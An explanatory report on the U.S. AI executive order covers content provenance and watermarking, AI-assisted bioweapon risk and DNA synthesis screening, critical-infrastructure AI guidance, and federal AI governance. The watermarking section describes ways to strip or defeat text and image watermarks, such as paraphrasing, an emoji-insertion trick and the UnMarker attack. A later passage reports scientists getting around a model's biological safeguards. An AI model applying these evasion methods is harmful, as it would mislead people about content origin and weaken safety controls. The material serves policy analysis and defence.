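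On its web page *Executive Order on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2025), NIST calls AI 100-4 its "first synthetic content guidance report". That sounds like the second step, though NIST doesn't say so on the page. If it was, OMB would have had until 19 May 2025 to instruct agencies, but Trump revoked the order that January.

### Signed provenance records

NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (AI 100-4, 2024) reviews the main techniques and concludes that none is enough by itself. One technique is to attach a provenance record to a file, describing its origin and edits. Anyone can rewrite an ordinary record, so newer systems add a digital signature. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

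When a photographer takes a picture with a C2PA camera, the camera computes a hash, a short code that changes if even one pixel does. It signs the hash and the record with a private key, a secret number stored in the camera. A reader's software recomputes the hash and checks the signature with the matching public key. It also checks that a trusted authority has vouched for the key's owner.

A valid signature shows that the key's holder signed this record and that nobody has altered the picture or the record since. It doesn't show that the record is true, or that the picture shows the flood described in the caption. Anyone who extracts the key can sign fakes. In September 2025, a photographer got Nikon's Z6III camera to sign an image it hadn't taken, and Nikon suspended the signing service and revoked its certificates.

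Losing the record is a much more common problem. Many platforms strip such data from uploads, partly to protect privacy, and screenshots don't preserve it. In October 2025, the Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with a C2PA record to eight platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description.

### Visible labels

A visible label can be a logo on an image, a spoken notice in a recording or a line of text beside a post. It needs no special software, but it proves only that someone chose to add it, and anyone can crop out a logo in the corner.

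Readers may also misunderstand provenance information. NIST cites research in which people trusted even honest content less when its provenance information was marked incomplete than when they saw none. Readers can also easily take the label "AI-generated", which describes how an image was made, to mean "manipulated", which warns that the image may deceive.

### Watermarks

An invisible watermark is a pattern in the content itself, so it can survive when a platform strips the file's metadata. A simple watermark changes the last binary digit of some pixels' color values, but compressing or cropping the image can destroy it. Stronger methods spread the pattern across the whole image or embed it in the random noise from which many image generators start.

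A watermark suggests that content came from a particular tool, but the lack of one proves little, since the tool used may not add watermarks or someone may have removed it. An attacker can often remove a watermark by adding noise to an image and then using AI to clean it up. UnMarker, an attack that Kassis and Hengartner of the University of Waterloo published in 2025, reduced the detection rate of even the most resistant scheme they tested to 43%. Attackers can also forge a watermark to make a real photograph look fake.

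Text is harder to watermark because it has less room for a hidden pattern. One well-known method works on tokens, which a model produces one at a time:

1. Before each token, the software combines the preceding text with a secret key to sort the vocabulary into a "green" half and a "red" half. The split looks random and changes at every step.
2. It makes green tokens somewhat more likely. Suppose the model would choose "fast" 60% of the time and "quick" 40%, and only "quick" is green. Doubling the weight of "quick" raises its chance to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.6), or 57%.
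3. A detector with the same key recreates the splits and counts the green tokens.

In 200 tokens of ordinary text, about 100 should be green, with a standard deviation (the typical chance variation) of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 7.1. If the detector finds 140 green tokens, that is 5.7 standard deviations above the expected count, which would happen by chance in fewer than one in ten million texts. In a 20-token text, the same 70% share is 14 green tokens, which ordinary text would reach about 6% of the time.

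Rewriting the text weakens the evidence. If another model paraphrases it and the 140 falls to 110, ordinary text would score at least as high about 9% of the time. In one experiment that NIST cites, repeated paraphrasing cut the detection rate to 20% for texts of about 225 words. A user can also ask the model to put an emoji after every word and then delete the emojis, so the detector no longer has the text that determined the splits. The method also hardly works on a prompt like "1 + 1 =", because there is only one sensible answer.

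### Detectors and false alarms

Other detectors look for accidental traces of AI generation, such as shadows that don't match the light or unusually predictable wording. They don't need cooperation from whoever made the content, but they can only estimate how likely it is to be synthetic.

Detectors also struggle with content from generators they weren't trained on. NIST cites a 2023 paper in which image detectors were right only 61% to 70% of the time on such content. Text detectors do little better than chance on short passages, and they wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers as AI-made more often than writing by native speakers. NIST started a series of public challenges in 2024 to measure and improve these tools.

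Even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms if synthetic content is rare. Suppose a newspaper receives 10,000 photographs, of which 100 are AI-made, and its detector classifies 98% of each kind correctly. It flags 98 of the AI-made photographs but also 198 of the 9,900 real ones, so two-thirds of its 296 alarms are wrong. If half of the photographs were AI-made, only 2% of the same detector's alarms would be wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate, but a poor basis for accusing a student of cheating.

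### Sexual images of children and of adults who did not consent

Section 4.5(a) also asked for ways to prevent generative AI from producing child sexual abuse material and intimate images of real people without their consent. Labels do little here, because such an image can humiliate its victim even if everyone knows it is fake. NIST listed measures for each stage:

- remove abusive images from the training data;
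- block prompts that ask for them;
- check each output before showing it to the user;
- store hashes of confirmed images in shared databases, so that platforms can recognize copies;
- red-team the model before release.

Each of these safeguards has gaps. The creators of LAION-5B, a widely used set of training images, tried to filter it, but researchers still found real child sexual abuse material in it. A model can also produce such material by combining what it learned from innocent pictures of children and legal sexual pictures of adults. A filter can't detect whether an adult consented. Red-teaming is legally risky because producing child sexual abuse material is a crime even in a test, so NIST suggested testing whether a model can make each component separately and whether it is good at combining concepts.

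Provenance marks could even do harm if an abuser added one to a real image to make investigators think that no child was involved.

Congress later made it a crime to publish intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, including AI-made images. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, also requires platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request.

### The case against labelling

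Critics object that labels miss the people who matter most, since a propagandist can run an open model and delete the code that adds the watermark. This is largely true, and it limits what any rule on AI companies can do, but labels still help with the many people who use ordinary tools and don't try to hide that they used AI. The objection applies less to signing genuine content, because a forger still can't produce the government's signature. For that reason, OMB's missing instructions are the most regrettable gap in section 4.5.

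Compulsory labels can also burden speech. In October 2024, a federal judge blocked most of a California law on election deepfakes, partly because the label it required on parody could fill the whole screen. Hidden marks don't interfere with the message, but one that carries detailed information could expose an anonymous critic. A watermark that records only that AI made the content avoids most of that risk. Section 4.5 largely avoided the constitutional problem because it would have labelled only the government's own content.

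### Laws that do require marks

| Rules | Who must act | Main duty | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's labelling measures | AI services and platforms | Add visible labels and hidden marks to AI-made content | 1 September 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Providers of generative AI | Mark images, audio, video and text so that software can detect them | 2 August 2026 |
| California AI Transparency Act | Providers with over a million monthly users | Put hidden marks in images, audio and video; offer a visible label and a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |

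The EU law also requires people who create deepfakes with AI to disclose that the content is AI-made, with lighter rules for art and satire. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed giving providers of generators already on the market another six months to start marking their output.

California left out text, which is sensible because paraphrasing easily defeats text watermarks. Each company's free detection tool only has to recognize that company's own content, so someone with a suspicious image may have to try several. An amendment signed in October 2025 addresses the problem the Washington Post found. From 1 January 2027, large platforms must show users a file's provenance data and must not knowingly strip it out.

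## How did the order try to keep AI from helping to make biological and other weapons?

The order's main practical defense against AI-assisted biological weapons was to require scientists with federal research money to buy custom DNA from suppliers that screened their orders and customers. This requirement outlasted the order, and in November 2026 the Trump administration replaced it with a stricter version that still covers only federally funded buyers. The order also called for two studies of how AI might help weapon makers, and for a security review of the government's data.

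### Why the drafters singled out biology

Section 4.4 covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, "with a particular focus on biological weapons". The order gives no reason for this focus, but a likely one is that an infectious disease can spread far beyond the place where someone releases it. A nuclear weapon could also kill a great many people, but it requires material that governments guard closely, while biology laboratories routinely order DNA over the internet.

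A general chatbot could add to the danger by coaching a novice through work that normally takes years of training. A specialist model trained on biological data, often called a biological design tool, could help a skilled user design new proteins or genetic material. The drafters worried about both risks, so the order's reporting duties covered models that could help novices and set a lower compute threshold for biology models.

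A biological design has to be physically made before it can cause harm. For this reason, the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), one of the two studies, describes the screening of DNA orders as an important checkpoint. Screening also works the same way whether the buyer got help from a chatbot, a design tool or a textbook. The order had no comparable checkpoint for chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. For those, it relied on the other study and the Energy Department's testing tools.

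### The two studies

Section 4.4(a) gave the Secretary of Homeland Security 180 days to evaluate how people could misuse AI to develop any of these weapons, and how AI could help counter them. The Secretary had to consult the Energy Department, AI companies, academics and outside model evaluators as appropriate, and then submit a report assessing which types of model might pose a risk and recommending ways to regulate or oversee their training, release and use. This was one of the few places where the drafters openly asked for proposals to regulate AI models.

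The Department of Homeland Security's report, published in June 2024, warned that AI could lower the barriers to such attacks for people at every skill level, and that known gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security added to the risk. The department relied mostly on consultation, so the warning is based more on expert judgment than on measurements of what people can do with AI.

The Defense Department had 120 days to hire the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, which advise the government on science, for a second study. It came out in March 2025, after Trump had revoked the order. A committee assessed how much biological design tools add to what scientists can already do. It divided laboratory work into designing, building, testing and learning from the results, and found that AI helps most with coming up with ideas and designs. The committee then looked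 at three possible misuses:

- **Designing toxins.** Existing tools could do this, but the harm would probably stay local.
- **Making an existing pathogen more virulent.** Tools might predict some narrow features linked to virulence, but there was too little data, and the biology was too complex, for them to do much more.
- **Designing a new virus from scratch.** No available tool could do it, and the committee knew of no data that could train one.

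The committee's last finding no longer holds for viruses in general. In September 2025, researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the designs worked. These viruses don't infect people, so they are far from the epidemic threats that concerned the committee.

The committee expected its findings to become outdated, so it recommended an "if-then" strategy, in which officials decide in advance which developments should trigger a closer look. For example, if researchers found clear links between viral sequences and virulence, officials would test whether AI models could now predict or design virulence. The committee gave this job to the Defense Department and the U.S. AI Safety Institute. The strategy is sensible for a fast-moving field, but it requires someone to keep monitoring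 developments after the committee's work ends.

### Government data as a source of risk

The committee considered biological data the best early sign of what AI models would soon be able to do, because a model can't learn patterns that are missing from its data. Section 4.7 of the order rested on a similar idea. It gave the Chief Data Officer Council, a body of agency data officials, 270 days to write guidelines for spotting federal data that could help someone develop weapons or autonomous hacking tools. Agencies then had 180 days to review every data set in their inventories.

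However, federal law also pushes agencies to publish their data in forms that computers can read. The drafters recognized that a data set that is harmless alone can be risky when combined with other information, but having to check those combinations makes a thorough review almost impossible. An agency with 1,000 data sets would have to check 499,500 pairs, as well as combinations with information already on the internet.

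The National Academies committee wanted agencies to create and share more biological data suited to AI, because the same data helps researchers develop vaccines and drugs. Agencies following both pieces of advice would have had to publish more data and check it more carefully. The reviews were not yet due when Trump revoked the order.

### Do chatbots help novices?

The committee studied design tools, so its fairly reassuring findings provide little evidence about chatbots. Two experiments published in February 2026 tested novices directly, with different results.

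In a study reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026), novices tried to solve difficult biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Some had chatbots and the rest had only the internet. Those with chatbots were about four times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four problem sets with expert scores. The chatbots often did better alone than the novices did with them, so the novices were not using them as well as they could have.

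*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned novices to work on five tasks with chatbots or with only the internet, in 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. About 5% of the chatbot group completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 7% of the internet-only group. The difference was not statistically significant, and the chatbot group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks.

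The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can supply an answer but can't give a beginner hands-on skill. The laboratory trial is less reassuring than it looks, though. Only nine of the 153 participants finished the main sequence, so the researchers could have missed a real but moderate effect. They also tested models from mid-2025, which are far behind those of late 2026.

Companies' safeguards also don't fully solve the problem. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that working scientists had got around its models' biological safeguards. Anthropic did not claim that the scientists meant any harm.

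### The 2024 screening framework

The government first published voluntary guidance on screening DNA orders in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) revised it in 2023. HHS (2023) recommended that suppliers check each order, verify the customer's identity, and follow up if an order contains a "sequence of concern", meaning genetic material that could contribute to a disease or a toxin's effects.

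Section 4.4(b) of the order turned this advice into a condition of federal funding. The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) had 180 days to write a framework, and agencies that fund life-sciences research then had 180 days to require their grantees to buy only from suppliers that followed it. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) appeared on 29 April 2024, almost on time.

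The framework covered providers, which sell made-to-order DNA and RNA, and manufacturers, which sell benchtop synthesizers, machines that make short pieces of DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. Either could qualify by signing a statement that it followed the framework. After revisions in September 2024, someone with authority to speak for the company had to sign the statement and update it by 1 January each year. A company that stopped following the framework had to tell its customers.

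A supplier that attested to following the framework had to assess every customer's identity. If a customer's order contained a sequence of concern, the supplier also had to verify that the customer had a legitimate use for it, such as vaccine research at a known institute. The supplier could skip this verification for exempted sequences that posed no known risk. The framework also called for suppliers to report suspicious orders.

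The sequence checks were to become stricter in two phases. According to a guide from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, suppliers would first compare each stretch of 200 nucleotides (the letters of DNA) with sequences from organisms and toxins that the government already regulated. From 13 October 2026, they would check stretches of 50 nucleotides and try to screen for other sequences known to contribute to disease or toxicity, even from unregulated organisms. Checking shorter stretches makes it harder to evade screening but also flags more harmless sequences, so the delay gave suppliers time to improve their software.

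The order called for "verifiable" screening, but suppliers could choose their own software and attest to their own compliance. Two other tasks in section 4.4(b) were meant to make these attestations more reliable. NIST had to work with industry on technical standards and ways to check that suppliers met them. The Department of Homeland Security had to develop a way to stress-test suppliers' screening and report on the results every year.

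### Why the drafters used research money

The drafters had no obvious statute that would let the President order every DNA company to screen its customers. The Congressional Research Service notes that no overarching federal law governs biosecurity, and that the one program with enforceable legal penalties covers only listed agents and toxins. But funding agencies already attach conditions to their grants. The screening condition also applied to researchers outside the United States if they had American funding, according to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security (2025).

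The weakness of the screening requirement is that it applies only to buyers who use federal funding. If a university laboratory with a federal grant and a start-up with private investors both want the same piece of DNA from a supplier that has never screened anyone, the university has to buy elsewhere, but the start-up can place its order and the supplier breaks no rule by filling it. A person planning an attack is also unlikely to be using a federal grant. OSTP expected other research funders to adopt the requirement, and a supplier with many university customers might find it simpler to screen everyone. But a supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

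An open letter in June 2026 called for a law requiring DNA synthesis screening, as GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) reports. The signers included the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American DNA companies, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). FAI helped organize the letter. Companies have a commercial reason to support a law, since careful firms lose business to rivals that skip the checks. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that a universal rule would give compliant companies an advantage, because the others would lose access to the world's largest market for synthetic DNA.

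Skeptics doubt that AI has changed the risk much. The Congressional Research Service notes that AI-generated designs may not work when someone makes them, and some people think developers exaggerate what AI can do in biology. The laboratory trial and much of the National Academies study support these doubts. They are a reasonable argument against heavy duties on AI developers, but a poor argument against screening DNA orders. The government began recommending screening in 2010, long before chatbots became a concern, and screening would be justified even if AI added no risk.

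However, AI may make screening harder. NIST has warned that AI could design dangerous sequences that current screening software would miss, and the National Academies committee wanted more research on using AI to improve the software.

### From revocation to replacement

The framework stayed in place after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Federally funded researchers had until April to comply, so the requirement had barely taken effect when Trump signed Executive Order 14292, on the safety of biological research, on 5 May 2025. ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, said agencies would revise or replace the framework under the new order. They had 90 days, until early August.

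Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 supported the basic idea, calling for all institutions with federal research funding to use suppliers that screen sequences and customers, and for enforcement in place of voluntary attestation. But the August deadline passed with no new framework, and Legis1 reported that there was still none in July 2026. The stricter phase of Biden's framework was due in October 2026, and universities and suppliers still didn't know what would replace that framework.

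The White House issued its National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. Two sources describe the changes: *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that also works on biological threats, and *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, from CITI Program, a research-training organization.

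| | 2024 framework | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buyers covered | Recipients of federal life-sciences funding | The same |
| How a supplier qualifies | Signs its own attestation | Meets federal standards and appears on a public list |
| Screening software | Supplier's choice | NIST tests and verifies it |
| Length checked | Stretches of 200 nucleotides, falling to 50 in October 2026 | Every order of 50 nucleotides or more |
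| Benchtop machines | Manufacturers attest and check buyers | Machine must also refuse any job that a verified screener hasn't authorized, with limited offline exceptions |

Suppliers must also keep records for at least eight years, and verified screeners must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding at once and be ineligible for it for up to five years, and the violation can count against the whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

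This is a clear improvement on letting suppliers vouch for themselves, but it depends heavily on NIST, whose duties are "subject to the availability of funding". *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report, collected reactions from American scientists. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomed the move to verified screening but doubted that NIST would get enough money for so much work in so little time. Kevin Esvelt of MIT worried that someone could split an order among several suppliers so that none saw all of it. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that the rules for benchtop machines cover only new ones, and that scientists can alter existing organisms without ordering synthetic DNA at all.

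The 2026 policy, which succeeds the DNA provisions of Biden's order, places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers but not on companies that build AI models. A separate White House policy of July 2026 on high-risk biological research also does not cover purely computational work unless it involves an "entity of concern", such as a country of concern. Biden's order had also required AI developers to report any tests of whether their models could help with biological weapons, and that requirement has no successor.

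### Bills in Congress

In *Report Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation urged the White House to ask Congress for clearer authority to regulate DNA synthesis outside federally funded research. Both chambers now have bipartisan bills on the subject, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197. The House bill dates from 31 August 2026 and went to the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

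NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and cover every supplier that sells in the United States or exports from it. The Commerce Department would have a year to write binding rules, and NIST would test the screening software, including against AI-designed sequences. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that such a law could spread screening abroad, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell to American customers.

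Hopkins also sees congressional gridlock as an obstacle, despite support from both parties and industry. Any bill that hasn't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and NTI is already aiming for a law early in the next Congress.

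## What did the order require for critical infrastructure and cyber defense?

Section 4.3 called for yearly reviews of how AI could endanger services such as power, water and banking, and for safety guidelines for the companies that run them. It went further than most of the order by telling officials to take steps toward making parts of those guidelines mandatory. Agencies delivered the first reviews and the guidelines on time, but none appears to have made the guidelines binding before Trump revoked the order.

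### Sixteen sectors and nine lead agencies

Federal law defines critical infrastructure as physical or virtual systems and assets so vital that losing them would have a "debilitating impact" on security, the national economy, or public health or safety. Federal policy divides it into 16 sectors: energy, nuclear power and materials, dams, water, transport, communications, information technology, finance, health care, emergency services, food and farming, chemicals, critical manufacturing, the defense industry, government facilities, and commercial facilities.

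Each sector has at least one lead agency, officially called a sector risk management agency, which advises the sector's companies and helps them assess risks. There are nine lead agencies, including the Treasury for financial services and the Environmental Protection Agency for water. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) is a lead agency for 11 of the 16 sectors, according to MeriTalk (2024), and shares some of them with other departments. Its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) coordinates the work across sectors.

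### From assessments to mandates

Section 4.3(a) set out three steps:

1. By late January 2024, and at least once a year after that, the lead agencies and the sectors' regulators had to assess how AI could make infrastructure more vulnerable to failures, physical attacks and cyber attacks.
2. By late April 2024, DHS had to work NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, "as appropriate", into safety guidelines for owners and operators.
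3. Within 240 days of those guidelines, the President's national security adviser and the OMB director had to coordinate agencies' work to "develop and take steps" to mandate the guidelines, or suitable parts of them.

The Federal Register text only encouraged independent regulators to help with the assessments and to consider mandates of their own.

DHS published its guidelines on 29 April 2024, so the third step was due on 25 December, less than four weeks before Trump took office. By then, officials only had to "take steps" toward a mandate, which they could arguably do by holding meetings and drafting plans. Rulemaking is slow, so even if everyone had met the deadline, Trump would probably have inherited proposals rather than finished rules. No agency appears to have published a proposal.

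### The Treasury's report on banks

In March 2024, the U.S. Department of the Treasury published *Managing Artificial Intelligence-Specific Cybersecurity Risks in the Financial Services Sector*, the public report that section 4.3 required. It draws on 42 interviews with banks, technology firms, data providers and anti-fraud companies, so it mostly records what the industry believed about its own risks.

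Impersonation was one of the industry's chief worries. In one early case, fraudsters reportedly faked a chief executive's voice to get nearly $250,000 from a British subsidiary. In 2024, others reportedly posed as a company's chief financial officer and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer $25 million. The Treasury warned that even a live video call may no longer be enough to confirm a known client's identity.

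Banks' own AI systems are also targets. An attacker can corrupt the data a model learns from, or query the model enough times to build a working copy from its answers. Many experts told the Treasury that banks could manage most of these risks the way they manage other computer risks, but some banks doubted that their existing procedures would cover generative AI.

The most useful finding was that small banks have too few past fraud cases to train effective models on their own data. One large firm estimated that it had halved fraud with models trained entirely on its own records, and the Treasury expected fraudsters shut out of large firms to move on to smaller ones. Banks could reduce the problem by pooling their data, but no clearinghouse existed that could share it quickly with institutions of every size.

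The Treasury took no position on whether banks needed new rules, but pointed out that existing rules on information security and risk management already applied to their AI systems. A mandate under section 4.3 would therefore probably have changed banking less than sectors with weaker regulation.

### Homeland Security's guidelines

DHS based its April 2024 guidelines on the first round of sector assessments. The guidelines sort the risks into three categories: attacks using AI, attacks on AI systems, and failures in the design or use of AI.

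A water utility that uses AI to decide how much chlorine to add faces three kinds of risk. A criminal could use AI to attack the utility, for example by having a chatbot write a convincing email that tricks an employee into revealing a password. Someone could also attack the AI itself by feeding the dosing system false sensor readings. Even with no attacker involved, the system could choose the wrong dose after an unusual storm. The operator has to plan for all three, since better staff training might keep the email from working but would not prevent the dosing error after a storm.

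The lead agencies identified more than 150 beneficial uses of AI, according to Industrial Cyber's *US DHS delivers safety and security guidelines to secure critical infrastructure*. Most sectors used AI for tasks that were already partly automated, and predictive systems were more common than generative ones.

The advice follows the four functions of NIST's framework, and much of it is very general. Under "govern", for instance, operators should take ownership of security outcomes and "embrace radical transparency". An inspector cannot check that a utility has embraced transparency the way they can check that its dosing system has a manual backup. Regulators would have had to write much more specific requirements before they could enforce any of the advice, which made the 240-day deadline even less realistic.

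### What the first assessments left out

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reviewed the first assessments in *DHS Needs to Improve Risk Assessment Guidance for Critical Infrastructure Sectors* (2024). The 17 assessments included one for each sector and one for election infrastructure, which is part of the government facilities sector. GAO checked each against six activities it considered the foundation of a sound risk assessment.

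| Activity | Fully done | The rest |
|---|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 of 17 | 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 of 17 | None |
| Identify potential risks | 0 of 17 | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | 0 of 17 | None measured both likelihood and harm |
| Identify ways to reduce risks | 16 of 17 | 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to risks | 0 of 17 | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

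The agencies were good at listing dangers, but only one assessment estimated how likely any of them were. Officials need to know both likelihood and harm to decide what to deal with first. A poisoned model that shuts down a substation would do more damage than a forged voice message to an engineer, but the forged message may deserve attention sooner if it is a hundred times as likely.

The agencies blamed the 90-day deadline and the lack of data about a fast-changing technology. Both excuses are reasonable, since nobody had a long record of AI failures in dams from which to calculate odds. But the template DHS gave them in late 2023 was also at fault, because it left out likelihood, an overall level of risk, and any link between each risk and the measures meant to reduce it.

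DHS issued a better template in August 2024, but it still didn't fully cover likelihood. GAO recommended that DHS fix the remaining gaps and share the new version with every lead agency in time for the second round of assessments, due in January 2025. DHS agreed and promised more guidance by 31 March 2025, after the January deadline. Trump revoked the order days before the second assessments were due.

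The recommendation was still open in February 2026, when GAO recorded a new estimated completion date of 31 March 2027. DHS explained that the government had paused work on National Security Memorandum 22 while it reviewed its infrastructure policy. Biden had issued that memorandum in April 2024 to strengthen infrastructure security generally, and its principles included setting minimum requirements for managing risk. The pause therefore also delayed another possible way of creating binding rules.

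### The AI Safety and Security Board

Section 4.3 also required DHS to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board to advise the Secretary and infrastructure operators. DHS's *Establishment of the Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board* (2024) made the board "solely advisory" and allowed up to 35 members. The Secretary chaired it without a vote. DHS cited the "sensitive nature" of the subject in exempting the board from the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which normally opens such committees' meetings and records to the public.

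SecurityInfoWatch's *New DHS Artificial Intelligence Safety and Security Board tags public/private sectors* (2024) lists the board's 22 original members. Thirteen ran large companies, and ten of those were technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Alphabet and Nvidia. The other nine were public officials, civil rights leaders, academics and heads of research and policy groups.

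Critics quickly objected to the board's mix of members. *Big Tech is pouring hundreds of billions into AI* (Goldman, 2024) quotes AI researcher Timnit Gebru, who wrote that "foxes guarding the hen house is an understatement". Goldman also noted that developers of open models had no significant representation on the board. Meta, xAI, and Hugging Face were all absent. Alejandro Mayorkas, then Secretary of Homeland Security, replied that the executives understood the board's mission, which was not "about business development".

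Gebru's comparison overstates the power of the board, which could not make rules or approve products. Writing useful advice on AI in infrastructure is also hard without the companies that supply the AI. A better complaint is that the board included few of the people who would have to follow its advice. It had the heads of Delta Air Lines and Occidental Petroleum, but nobody from a bank or hospital and no executive of an electric or water utility.

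The board's main product was the Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure, which it published with DHS on 14 November 2024, according to Akin Gump's *DHS Issues Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2024). The framework divides responsibility among cloud and computing providers, AI developers, infrastructure owners and operators, civil society, and the public sector. This addresses a real problem, because if a power company loses control of a substation while running one firm's model in another firm's data center, each of the three companies could blame the others.

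But the framework was voluntary. Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure* reported that Mayorkas said it was up to companies to adopt it. He said this six weeks before the deadline for officials to take steps toward a mandate.

On 20 January 2025, DHS's acting secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees, including the board, citing a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to Reuters. A letter of 29 January on the website of the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" and urged DHS to reinstate the members or quickly appoint qualified replacements. DHS instead abolished the board and seven other advisory bodies, effective 7 March. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025)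 cites Trump's order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy, not his orders on AI, as the reason.

### Two pilots on finding software flaws

Section 4.3(b) gave the Defense Department and DHS 180 days to each complete a pilot project on using AI defensively. The pilots were to test whether AI, such as large language models, could help find and fix flaws in important government software and networks. Defense was responsible for national security systems and DHS for the rest. Both had until late July 2024 to report to the national security adviser on what they had found, fixed and learned.

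CISA ran the DHS pilot from late 2023 to early 2024. It tested whether security products that used AI found more flaws than products that didn't, on federal partners' networks and in a controlled environment. CISA's *Pilot for Artificial Intelligence Enabled Vulnerability Detection* reported lukewarm results. AI worked best as a supplement to existing tools. Some products took analysts a long time to learn and gave negligible improvement, and some behaved unpredictably in ways that were hard to diagnose.

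CISA's public summary omits the number of flaws found or fixed, so outsiders can't tell how close the comparison was. The Defense Department apparently never published its results.

The pilot covered only products available by the end of 2023, and its findings soon became outdated. By August 2026, AI systems were identifying flaws at "unprecedented speed and volume", according to the law firm Wiley's *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, and the difficulty had shifted from finding flaws to deciding which to fix first. At the Black Hat security conference that month, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization", urging organizations to spend their limited resources on the flaws most likely to affect critical systems. CISA also advised them to automate this sorting where possible.

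### What still stands

No agency appears to have formally withdrawn the Treasury's report, the April 2024 guidelines or the November 2024 framework. All three were voluntary, and a utility or bank can still follow their advice. DHS planned to update its guidelines as the technology changed but apparently never issued a new version. CISA (2025) has archived its AI roadmap, which included its tasks under the order.

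Trump's order of 2 June 2026 includes some of the same work. It directs CISA to expand AI-based defensive tools and make security services easier to get for operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and utilities, according to Greenberg Traurig's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). The Treasury must also set up a voluntary clearinghouse through which companies can coordinate finding flaws and distributing fixes.

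## What rules did the order set for the government's own AI, civilian and military?

The order left most rules for the government's own AI to later documents. OMB wrote binding guidance for civilian AI, and Biden signed a separate memorandum for military and intelligence systems. Trump's OMB replaced the civilian guidance in April 2025 but kept much of it. Trump replaced Biden's memorandum in June 2026 and dropped most of its written limits on officials, while the Pentagon made new demands of its AI suppliers.

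### Where the line runs

Which rules apply depends on the system, so one agency can be subject to both sets. Section 10.1(i), in the Federal Register text, exempts any AI in a national security system from OMB's guidance and leaves it to the memorandum that section 4.8 called for. Federal law doesn't count routine administrative systems as national security systems. OMB's guidance therefore covers an AI tool that looks for mistakes in the Pentagon's payroll, but not one that picks out tanks in satellite images for the army.

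The order gave OMB 150 days to write its guidance. OMB published a draft two days after Biden signed the order and took comments until 5 December 2023, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It issued the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), on 28 March 2024, the day it was due. Officials usually call the final version M-24-10.

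M-24-10 had a firmer legal basis than most of the work under the order because it also relied on two statutes, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act. Both define "agency" to include independent regulators, so OMB could set rules for how the Federal Trade Commission uses AI, even though the order did not bind the commission. The statutes also remained in force after Trump revoked the order, which helps explain why he told OMB to revise its guidance rather than withdraw it.

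### Chief AI officers and risky uses

Each agency had 60 days to name a chief AI officer, who would promote AI in the agency, manage its risks and list the agency's uses of AI each year. An agency could give the job to an existing official, such as its chief information officer, if that person knew enough about AI. The largest agencies also had to set up a board of senior officials to oversee the work.

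The strictest rules covered only "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. To classify a system, an agency had to ask whether its output was a "principal basis" for a decision or action. OMB listed uses it presumed to fall into one of these groups, including controlling dams and power grids, recognizing faces for the police, screening job applicants and deciding who gets government benefits. The strictest rules would not apply to a program that corrects spelling in internal emails.

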